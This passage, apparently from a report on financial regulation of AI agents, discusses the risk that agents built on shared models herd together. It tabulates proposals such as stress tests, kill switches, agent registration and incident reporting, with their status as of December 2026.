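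In 2001 Jón Daníelsson and colleagues at the London School of Economics raised a similar objection to planned international banking rules that relied on banks' own statistical measures of risk. They argued that when markets became turbulent, these measures would rise at every bank at once and push them all to sell. The objection is strongest against rules that set a fixed number or require a particular method. Regulators could avoid much of the problem by requiring each firm to have a trigger but letting it choose the level, or even by checking that firms' triggers differ. The objection is much weaker against tests, registers and incident reports, through which authorities learn more without dictating what agents do.

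### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

By early December, most official activity had produced guidance or research rather than law. The FCA had published guidance in November for companies that build agents, and the UK Treasury had announced plans to consult on how payment rules should adapt to agents. That consultation concerns consent and liability more than herding.

| Proposal | Gap it addresses | Authority needed | Status |
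|---|---|---|---|
| Stress tests with firms' own agents | No firm knows how others' agents will react | Little for banks; voluntary participation or new powers for others | Treasury Committee recommendation; the Bank of England is running simulations instead |
| Kill switch for a faulty model | Trading halts can't single out a model | Labels on orders and powers over providers | A question Breeden has raised; no formal proposal |
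| Public-policy aims in agents' objectives | Agents ignore the harm they do together | Legislation or conduct rules | Research |
| Duty of loyalty to the user | Agents may serve someone else; does not address herding | Legislation for companies that are not already fiduciaries | Warner's suggestion; not law |
| SEC rule on predictive data analytics | Conflicts of interest at brokers and advisers; does not address herding | A new SEC proposal | Withdrawn in June 2025 |
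| Registration of agents | Authorities can't tell whose agents are acting, or on which model | Legislation | Hadfield's proposal; not law |
| Duties on model providers to test for herding and stage updates | Only the provider can see a change across many firms | Additions to existing AI laws, or wider powers over critical suppliers | EU and Californian duties cover other risks; the FCA is to decide on Mills's recommendations |
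| Limits on shared models | Monoculture | Capital rules for banks; legislation for consumer agents | No formal proposal |
| Reports of incidents among several agents | No provider sees the whole incident | Wider EU guidelines; a change to the high-risk list to cover trading | The Commission consulted on a narrower draft in 2025 |
| Regulators' monitoring agents | Supervisors are slow to see patterns across firms | Little, for data they already hold | The FCA is exploring them |
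| FSB practices | Weak control of AI inside each firm | None, because they are voluntary | Final version published in October 2026 |
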